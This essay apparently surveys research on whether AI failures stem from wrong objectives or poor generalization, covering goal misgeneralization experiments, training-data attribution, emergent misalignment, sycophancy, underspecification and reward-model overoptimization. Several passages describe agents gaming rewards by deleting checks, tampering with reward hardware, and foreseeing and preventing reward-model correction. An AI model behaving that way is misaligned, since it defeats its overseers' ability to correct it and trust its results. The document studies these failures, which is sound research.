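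We can calculate how many labels Ngo's test would require us to correct. If a repair works with probability $q$, the agent prefers repairing when fewer than $2{,}000q$ of the deletions earned a reward. When $q = 0.05$, the threshold is 100, so correcting 101 of the 200 wrong labels is enough. Those 101 labels are about half a percent of the data, which suggests a clear specification failure.

But the number of labels we blame partly measures how different the new bugs are. If repairs worked on 9% of the new bugs, 21 corrections would be enough, and if they worked on 1%, it would take 181. Above 10%, the agent would repair the bugs without any corrections. We could equally blame the difficulty of the bugs, since the agent would need no corrections if repairs worked slightly more than 10% of the time instead of 5%. We have no way to weigh 101 labels against five percentage points of difficulty,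 so we cannot say which was the main cause.

It also matters how we remove the shift. Restricting the agent to familiar bugs would prevent the failure, but adding the harder bugs to training would not if the reviewers kept making the same mistakes. Deleting checks would then earn more reward than repairing code on those bugs, so training would reinforce the deletions.

Shah thinks that looking for the root cause is generally a better way to think about failures intuitively than the other tests, but he cautions that there is often no single root cause.

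### Tracing behaviour to training data

Ngo hoped that training data attribution techniques, which assign responsibility to individual training examples, could supply the measurement his test needs. The most direct method is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. This is a but-for test in practice, though each one requires another training run.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $\phi$ measure some behaviour of a trained model with settings $\theta^*$, and let $w_m$ be the weight given to training example $z_m$. The estimated effect of that weight on the behaviour is

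$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on the example. The two gradients describe how small changes in the settings would affect the behaviour and the error. If the changes that reduce the error also increase the behaviour, the example gets a positive influence. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training error curves around $\theta^*$, and its inverse adjusts for the fact that some settings are easier to move than others. It is very expensive to compute for a large network, so researchers use approximations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes tracing undesirable behaviour through a model's internal representations instead, because existing methods struggle with the number of parameters in modern language models.

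Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such training tends to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. About 45% of this model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

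The estimates therefore picked up real differences between examples, but the misalignment did not depend on any small group of them. Training on a random 5% of the data was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment. Under a strict but-for test, no single example among the 5,900 would count as a cause, since the model would have become misaligned without it, even though the examples together plainly caused the misalignment. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model being trained, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the data from that of inductive bias.

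Their examples were answers for the model to imitate. Ngo framed his test in terms of reinforcement learning, where attribution is harder because the policy generates its own training data. If designers correct an early reward, the policy may then act differently and receive different rewards. There is therefore no fixed list of rewards in which to count how many would have to change.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model received a bonus reward for some responses containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", and Nautiyal measured how often it produced the word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining without the responses that had received the bonus lowered that rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage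 points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses at random made no difference.

Retraining had confirmed the cause, but gradient-based methods that needed less compute could not reliably find it. They picked out boosted responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but a control that ranked training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The control was mostly detecting which steps had trained the model at all. When Nautiyal scored individual responses and corrected for their fluency, the results differed between training runs, and even between two sets of responses from the same trained model.

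The bonus was also only one of the causes. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had trained on ten examples linking the two nonsense words. In one of the three runs, it still produced "QZXBT" on about 65% of the test prompts after retraining without the boosted responses. Nautiyal therefore says that the boosted responses caused the behaviour only relative to the model's starting point before reinforcement learning. The experiment covered one small model and one planted word, but a word that researchers planted should be easier to trace than a behaviour that nobody expected.

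A case from an ordinary training process is even harder to classify. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a factual question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. In the language model OLMo 3 7B, the rate of these switches rose from 12% to 32% during a stage of training on pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as preferred. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to the user as the smaller one.

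None of the pairs seemed to teach this. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never abandoned a correct answer in any of them. Blank and colleagues used an attribution method to remove up to 60,000 suspect examples, with little effect on the behaviour. But when they trained only on the pairs from the large and small models, the rate was 35%. It fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in all of those pairs.

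If good feedback means preferring the better of two answers, the original labels were mostly good, and this was a failure of generalization. The causal test supports both classifications, as it did for the boat race. Tens of thousands of labels would have to change, which suggests generalization, but they all follow from one decision about which models to use, which suggests specification. Swapping the labels would be a poor fix, since it trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers, but it shows that the labels had a large effect on the behaviour.

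### When learning never stops

Both tests become harder to apply when a system keeps learning while it acts. A reader asked Shah about a superintelligence that emerges during training, with good feedback and no distribution shift. Shah answered that we can choose a moment and treat everything the system learned from before it as training data and everything after it as the test. For a catastrophe, he would choose the moment when the system starts to carry out its plan.

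Shah and colleagues used the same approach in an experiment called Tree Gridworld. An agent moves around a grid of ten cells by ten that begins with ten trees, and it earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. If $n$ trees remain, a new one appears with probability

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

With five trees left, this probability is about 0.22. It falls to 0.09 with one tree left and to one in a million with none. The environment never resets, so the best policy is to chop fewer trees when they become scarce.

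At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Its experience was equally consistent with "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As its skill grew, it cleared the trees in most of the 256 parallel copies of the environment, and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. Shah and colleagues treat the moment just before the collapse as the end of training, so they call the collapse goal misgeneralization.

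Whether the agent received good feedback depends on the period over which we judge it. The agent earned a point for chopping the last tree, which ruins the forest. If we judge each step separately, the feedback rewarded a wrong action, so this was a specification failure. Over the long run, however, an agent that chops sustainably earns the most points, so the reward was correct and the agent generalized badly.

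The causal test has a different problem. In the bug-fixing example, we could imagine the same agent without the harder bugs. Here the agent's own growing skill produced the shift, so we cannot imagine the same learning without the shift.

Ngo adapts his causal test to systems that keep learning after deployment by asking how easily their goals change. If a few rewards would correct the system, then the designers' choice of rewards during deployment is mainly responsible for a bad outcome, and he calls this an online outer alignment failure. If its goals resist correction, we have to look for an earlier cause. Better rewards might have worked earlier in training, when the goals were easier to change, or inductive bias might have been too strong all along. Ngo suggests that goals might resist correction if a system that gets punished for something learns only that people tend to catch that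 kind of misbehaviour.

He sees no need to fix the number of learning steps that separates the two cases. For anyone who wants a boundary, he borrows one from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, based on how quickly a system can do serious damage. If a system can cause a catastrophe in a handful of steps, even very good feedback will probably come too late. By this standard, a failure counts as online outer misalignment only if better feedback could have changed the system's goals in time.

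The diagnosis then depends partly on the system's environment. In other runs of Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero instead of one in a million. The agent again chopped down every tree, but the forest could never recover, so the agent could learn nothing useful from later rewards. Until the last tree fell, it had faced the same kind of task and the same rewards as in the runs with the higher minimum.

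Feedback can be better in this sense without being more accurate. A penalty for chopping when only a few trees remain would probably have prevented the collapse, even though the original reward already favoured the right policy in the long run. If we blame the reward whenever a different one would have helped, we will sometimes blame a reward that expressed the designers' goal correctly.

### Tampering with the reward

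Reward tampering, which Ngo treats as a separate category, is also hard to classify by these two tests. In his example, designers run the reward function on hardware that is easy to hack, and an agent learns the goal of hacking it. The agent's feedback is bad in one sense, because it receives a high reward for hacking. But the designers may still have specified the right reward, if the reward function gives hacking a score of zero and the agent overwrites that score before it takes effect.

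The causal test also fits badly when an agent can overwrite its rewards. Correcting the reward function will not stop the agent from doing so. More secure hardware might, but that changes neither the rewards that the designers chose nor the agent's inductive bias.

Ngo did not expect tampering to be a major reason why policies learn bad goals. He thought the strategy was so complicated that only an already misaligned agent would carry it out. If so, we would still have to find out how the agent became misaligned before it tampered with the hardware, and that failure could be one of specification or generalization.

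## Do gaps in the training data count as a wrong objective or as poor generalization?

The feedback test classifies CoinRun as a failure of generalization. But the designers chose the training levels as well as the reward, and those levels did not distinguish "collect the coin" from "go right". We could say that the designers gave the agent an incomplete objective, or that the agent generalized poorly. Researchers call it underspecification when many different solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

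### Equal scores, different solutions

Underspecification can arise without a neural network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in the outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. A forecaster who fits the model to early case counts can learn this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

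Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day early in an epidemic. A transmission rate of $\beta = 0.3$ and an infectious period of $D = 10$ days fit that growth, because $0.3 - 1/10 = 0.2$. So do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, because $0.7 - 1/2 = 0.2$. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 4.5% with the second. Better counts from the same early weeks would not show which pair is right, so the forecast depends on where the fitting program happens to start its search.

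The general definition concerns a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. A pipeline picks a predictor $f$ from some set $\mathcal{F}$ by making its average error, or risk, small on the training distribution $P$:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on an input $X$ whose correct answer is $Y$. D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of predictors whose risk is close to the lowest possible. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, this is

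$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{R}_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{R}_P(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. Engineers usually check a model on fresh examples from the training distribution, and every member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ passes that check. If we count lost reward as error, "collect the coin" and "go right" both belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$ on the CoinRun training levels.

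D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which the data favour the wrong solution. In one of their examples, a network that learned to diagnose skin lesions from photographs relied heavily on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs did not show, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss has to use the ink. In practice, the network would see lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

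A structural failure resembles the boat race even if every label is correct, because a better learner would rely on the ink even more. In an underspecified problem, a good solution scores as well as the bad ones, and training may or may not find it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of a collection of photographs showing cars in cities and birds in nature. A classifier can label these photographs correctly by recognizing either the object or the background. Nothing in the collection shows that the labels refer to objects, so the classifier could mislabel a bird on a city street.

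### Retraining with a different seed

D'Amour and colleagues propose a way to detect underspecification. If a failure is structural, two models trained the same way should have the same defects. If the pipeline is underspecified, a small arbitrary change may make it return a different member of $\mathcal{F}^*$. They therefore retrain a model several times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training. They confirm that the copies do equally well on ordinary test data, then compare them on stress tests, which probe situations unlike those in training.

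In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

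However, the copies averaged only 19.7% on the pixelated photographs. The differences between them are small compared with the average drop of 56 points. The seed test shows that training did not fully determine the copies' behaviour, but it does not explain why all 50 did so badly.

Seeds can also affect behaviour that an accuracy score does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences were, and all did about equally well on the ordinary test. They then checked, for various jobs, whether the models rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. A model could evidently do the task well without relying strongly on gender, but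 the training did not ensure this.

Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence against it. D'Amour and colleagues call their method "a conservative indicator". CoinRun's training levels gave agents no way to tell whether the goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level, yet Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. Changing the seed doesn't change the network design or the learning algorithm, so a strong inductive bias can push every run towards the same solution. Someone who used only the seed test could mistake CoinRun for a structural failure.

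In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 seeds. Most agents again strongly preferred the gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. The training was equally ambiguous in both cases, but whether agents from different seeds seemed to share a preference depended on the colour of the line in the test.

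Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way computers store images. Yellow is stored as a mix of red and green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either colour channel, and either works equally well in training. The line was also harder to see than the gem in the original maze, because shrinking the picture for the agent hid the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The original result is therefore weaker evidence of a general bias towards colour over shape than it first appeared.

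A few retrainings can miss rare behaviours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, ten retrainings have only about a 2% chance of producing such an agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models.

Teney and colleagues search for alternative solutions more directly. They train several models together and penalize them for responding to the same features of an image. This produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures while relying on different parts of them. They note that different starting points alone do not always produce significantly different models. Their method can therefore reveal underspecification that the seed test misses, but someone still has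 to decide which model is right.

### How many coins have to move?

Designers can reduce the ambiguity by adding training levels in which collecting the coin conflicts with reaching the end. Suppose they move the coin in a share $p$ of the levels, collecting it earns 1, and an agent that heads for the end misses every moved coin. An agent that always collects the coin then averages 1 per level, and one that always heads for the end averages $1 - p$.

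At $p = 0$ the two goals score the same, so the reward does not distinguish between them. At $p = 0.02$ the coin goal scores 1 and the simpler goal scores 0.98. Whether that 2% gap is enough for the agent to learn the coin goal depends on how strongly inductive bias favours the simpler one.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random position. Randomizing the position just 2% of the time made a large difference, and doing so more often helped further. But in another of their games, agents learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, the agents still tended to head for the corner, even though this no longer always led to the cheese. This continued until the region was quite large.

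Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the calculation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that training may stop at any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is at most $\varepsilon$, training may return a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal after deployment. In the coin example, training may produce a policy that pursues "reach the end" whenever $p \le \varepsilon$. They prove only that this can happen; whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

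They also measured the effect in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a general threshold.

The gap can also disappear if the intended goal is harder to pursue. Suppose a partly trained agent can reach the end in 95% of levels if it heads there, but can collect the coin in only 92% if it looks for it. With $p = 0.02$, heading for the end earns $0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.931$, which is more than 0.92. A perfect agent would earn more by looking for the coin, but this one earns more by heading for the end until $p$ exceeds about 3.2%. Earlier work cited by Langosco and colleagues makes the similar point that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

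### When the reward distinguishes the goals too weakly

In Monster Gridworld, a game Shah and colleagues used to study goal misgeneralization, a small gap arises without anyone moving an object. The agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

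Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100, or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields would still do well in the shortest episodes. In the test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after step 25. The agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it did not ignore apples entirely. The agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step episodes.

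Unlike training in CoinRun, this training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agent collected some apples and earned points for them, but none for picking up shields. But pursuing the wrong goal lowered the agent's score so little in 25 steps that training did not remove that goal. Here "always prefer shields" belongs to $\mathcal{F}^*$ only because the definition includes solutions that are slightly worse than the best one.

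### Goals that remain from earlier training

Inductive bias also depends on what a system has already learned. Developers train most modern AI systems in several stages, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how earlier stages affect an agent's choices in new situations. The agents navigated small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on just one of 12 goals, and others trained on one of these and then on one of 8 second goals, which gave 108 training pipelines. A later set of experiments added 190 agents whose mazes included distracting objects.

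After training, each agent faced 276 test environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. Some of the colours and shapes had never appeared as goals. Nothing in the training determined which object an agent should choose from such a pair, so its choices could have been erratic.

To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The higher an object's score relative to another's, the more likely the agent should be to choose it. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly consistent, even though training had not specified them. This figure measures prediction from an agent's other choices, not from its training history.

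The agents' preferences also reflected their whole training history. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect.

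Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, $w$, instead of the 4.8 million in its network. If $\phi$ is a list of an object's features, the agent's value for that object is $\phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn to value each feature and how learning about one affects the others. The method simulates each stage by adjusting $w$ in the direction that makes the agent more likely to pursue the current goal. Without distractors, a fully trained stage has approximately this effect:

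$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi,$$

where $1/\tau$ is the value that the goal reaches by the end of the stage. The fraction measures how far the goal falls short of that value, and the update spreads the shortfall over the goal's features.

For example, suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, none affects another, $\tau = 1$ and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red. The missing 0.5 is split equally between "red" and "ring", which leaves "red" at 0.75, "ring" at 0.25 and "cross" at 0.5. The agent now values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1, so it prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. If it had trained on the red ring first, it would prefer the red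 ring.

When Brown and Young fitted $S$ and the method's other shared settings to agents with one stage of training, the method successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. Over the full data, the values it assigned accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the Elo scores. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The experiments used one network design, one algorithm and a single seed for each agent, so they do not show how well the method would work for a large language model.

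One stage of training can leave gaps that earlier stages fill. Two agents that receive the same correct rewards in their final stage may still generalize differently because they began that stage with different goals.

### Ambiguity that correct feedback cannot remove

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward behind someone's behaviour, faces a related problem. Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons the true reward can be impossible to identify, and Langosco and colleagues borrow this distinction. First, the same behaviour can be best under different rewards in every situation. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Second, the same behaviour can be best under different rewards in all the situations observed so far, but not in others. Only this second kind of ambiguity can cause goal misgeneralization, and an observer can resolve it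 by looking at new situations.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a precise definition. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, if both have exactly the same best policies under every distribution $\sigma$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ available for training:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

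One example is an AI system that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right because the examples contain no bugs that the engineer would miss. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" therefore have the same best policies on these examples. The two objectives call for different predictions on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

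Friedl and colleagues prove that, in an ambiguous environment, training may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ in new situations. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The training method might return any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions.
- The two goals have exactly the same best policies there.
- In some new situation, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$.

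Perfect feedback on behaviour therefore cannot guarantee an honest system if the training method does not favour any one of several equally capable agents and the engineer would make mistakes outside training. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal agent imitates the engineer. This second case corresponds to a structural failure, because the feedback rewards the wrong goal.

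The first assumption removes inductive bias, since it allows the training method to return any of the optimal agents. Real training methods have strong inductive biases, and the theorem would not apply to one that reliably favoured honest answers. So the result shows that correct feedback on ambiguous data is not enough to select the intended goal and that something else is needed, but it does not predict that systems will misgeneralize.

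The definition is also strict. Moving the coin in one CoinRun level out of a million would make "go right" slightly worse than the best policy, so the environment would no longer count as ambiguous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem covers that case, because it allows for training that stops slightly short of the best score.

### Are the data part of the specification?

Gaps in the training data arguably count as a wrong objective, because an agent learns from its rewards and situations together. It never sees the reward program, which is why the two teams with different CoinRun programs ended up with identical agents. The designers could have shown the agent that they wanted the coin by moving it in a few levels, without changing the reward program or the learner. Longer episodes had a similar effect in Monster Gridworld.

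No single inductive bias would fill every gap correctly. Teney and colleagues point out that recognizing birds requires attention to shape, whereas for traffic signs it makes sense to prioritize colour. If the data fit both, they cannot determine which one the task requires. Teney and colleagues conclude that the missing knowledge has to come from outside the data, for example from someone who understands the task. If nobody supplies it, it seems unfair to blame the learner.

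Ngo objects that Wentworth's definition turns nearly every failure into a specification failure, and the same objection applies to this argument. As Teney and colleagues say, a finite set of examples is almost never enough to determine a task, and the purpose of a learning algorithm is to choose among the solutions that fit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this view when it describes goal misgeneralisation as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data.

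The seed experiments also support the learner's side. When two copies of a model train on the same data and only one fails a stress test, the difference cannot come from the data. Changing the learning method can also help when the reward and the pool of levels stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, the amount by which a policy's score falls short of the best possible score. If an agent always heads for the end of a CoinRun level, its regret is 0 when the coin is there and 1 when the coin has moved and the agent misses it. If it misses a moved coin in a fraction $p$ of levels, its average regret is $p$, which may be tiny, but its worst regret is 1 however rare those levels are.

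Some training methods look for levels with high regret and train the agent on them more often. In one maze game, these methods produced agents with the intended goal when only 1% of levels distinguished it from the unintended one, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. Using these methods changes the objective as well as the learner, because they minimize the worst regret instead of the average. They also need correct rewards in the rare levels, and if no such levels exist, they must be able to create some.

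The argument for blaming the data is strongest when $p = 0$, because nothing in the rewards could then lead the agent to the coin. Once $p$ is above zero, the intended goal earns the most reward, so it is more reasonable to expect the learner to find it. But there is no natural point at which the blame shifts from the data to the learner. Under Wentworth's definition, moving the coin in one level out of a million would turn CoinRun from a specification failure into a failure of optimization, although the agent would almost certainly behave as before. In practice, the difference in reward has to be large enough for the particular learner to respond to, and that depends on both the data and the learner.

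It can even be unclear whether a behavior comes from the data or the learner. Suppose one company trains an agent on red crosses, and a second company then trains it on red rings. If the agent still chases crosses, the first company can attribute this to the training data it chose, but for the second company, the attraction to crosses was already part of the learner's inductive bias.

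## When a learned reward model is exploited, what failed?

When two companies are involved, the same training can count as data from one point of view and as part of the learner from another. A similar ambiguity arises within a single project when developers train one model to supply the reward for another. If the reward model gives a high score to a bad answer unlike any in its training data, it has generalized badly, which is a robustness failure. A policy that learns to give that answer is doing what its training reward favours, which looks like a specification failure.

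### From human judgements to new answers

Nobody can write a short program that scores a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, and people are too slow to score every answer that training generates. The usual solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. They usually assume that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

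$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}},$$

where $R$ is the true reward. An answer that is better by 1 wins about 73% of its comparisons, and one that is better by 3 wins about 95%.

Next, the developers optimize a policy against the reward model. They can use reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, a simpler method that generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Both methods favour whatever the reward model scores highly, so the answers become less like the ones people compared to produce its training data. The reward model still scores these unfamiliar answers, usually with nobody checking the result.

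People giving feedback may reward behaviour that only looks right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. That is a specification failure, because the human judgements favoured the wrong behaviour. The policy may also fail to find high-scoring answers, which is poor learning. A failure is harder to classify when people judge correctly and the policy optimizes well, but the reward model gives the new answers the wrong scores.

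### A perfect judge is not enough

Suppose developers have a panel of judges who are always right about whether an outcome is good but need days to reach each verdict. That is too slow for training, so the developers train a reward model on the panel's verdicts. Its scores match the panel's verdicts on familiar outcomes but are wrong for some unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the agent tries only to earn a high score from the reward model. It will still cause harm if the highest-scoring outcome is harmful.

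There is some reason to expect this, because unfamiliar outcomes vastly outnumber familiar ones, and a function that fits all the verdicts may well reach its highest value on an unfamiliar outcome. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. When researchers search for the image that a network classifies most strongly as a dog, the result does not look like a photograph of a dog. Inductive bias rules out many wild functions, but a reward model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be wrong about the outcome that a strong optimizer will find.

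An agent that can plan makes the problem worse, because it can look for such outcomes without trying them first. In an extreme case, it could gain access to the reward model's parameters, calculate which situations would score highest and work out how to bring them about.

The usual safeguard is to keep collecting verdicts from the panel while the agent trains, and to use them to correct the reward model whenever the agent finds an exploit. This works if the agent discovers exploits by trial and error and the early attempts do little damage, but not if the first attempt is catastrophic. An agent that foresees the correction may also have a reason to prevent it, since the corrected model would no longer reward its plan.

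It is uncertain how likely this is. Reward models may become more robust as they become more capable, or the outcomes they score highest may turn out to be close to good ones. But the argument shows that a reward model that generalizes badly is enough to cause a disaster, even without a flawed source of reward or an unintended goal in the agent.

### A small error and the largest possible regret

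The reward model's average error can be small. In an invented example, a chatbot has three possible answers to a question, and the reward model is wrong about only one.

| Answer | Probability in the data | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model's expected error is $0.0001 \times 1.1 = 0.00011$, or about a hundredth of a percent of the range of true rewards. But a policy that maximizes the score always gives the harmful answer, so its regret is 1, the highest possible value. Testing might not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of not including the harmful one.

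A much larger error can be harmless, because the harm depends on whether errors favour bad answers that optimization can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. If the constant were 0.3, the model's expected error would be more than 2,700 times as large as in the example above, but it would still rank every answer correctly.

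### Which training data are safe?

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch, and ask which data distributions rule it out.

Let $D$ be the distribution of situations $s$ and actions $a$ in the reward model's training data. For a chatbot, these are prompts and answers. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the return of a policy $\pi$, which is the total reward it can expect when each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy's regret is then

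$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \frac{\max J_R - J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R - \min J_R}.$$

The definition of safety needs two numbers, a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$. It involves three properties of a reward model $\hat{R}$ and a policy $\hat{\pi}$:

- **Low error:** the average of $|\hat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a)|$ over $D$, divided by the range of $R$, is at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Full optimization:** no policy earns a higher return than $\hat{\pi}$ according to $\hat{R}$.
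- **Low regret:** $\mathrm{Reg}_R(\hat{\pi})$ is less than $L$.

The distribution $D$ is safe if every pair of reward model and policy with the first two properties also has the third. The distribution in the three-answer example is unsafe with $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00011$, because the reward model in the table is a counterexample.

Fluri and colleagues first prove that if $D$ gives every action in every situation some positive probability, then for any regret limit above zero there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make $D$ safe. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the error on every action must shrink too, even the rarest. Eventually $\hat{R}$ is so close to $R$ that any policy that is optimal for $\hat{R}$ stays within the regret limit under $R$.

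The required error may be extremely small, however. They prove that $D$ is safe whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J_R}{\text{range of } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L,$$

where a range is the highest possible value minus the lowest. The limit is proportional to the probability of the rarest action in the data, because an error there adds so little to the average.

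Suppose that the rarest action has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1. Suppose also that the range of $J_R$ is as large as it can be, which is the range of $R$ divided by $1-\gamma$. The first two factors then multiply to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and the error must be below

$$0.71 \times 0.000001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.00000007,$$

or about 7 in 100 million.

For a chatbot, one in a million is too high an estimate of the rarest answer's probability. If there are ten plausible words at each of 20 positions, there are $10^{20}$ possible answers, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-20}$. A better proof would not relax the requirement much, because the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In the three-answer example with $L = 1$, the bound guarantees safety for errors below about 0.00007. The exact limit is 0.0001, which is the error from raising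 the harmful answer's score from 0 to 1 so that it ties with the good answer.

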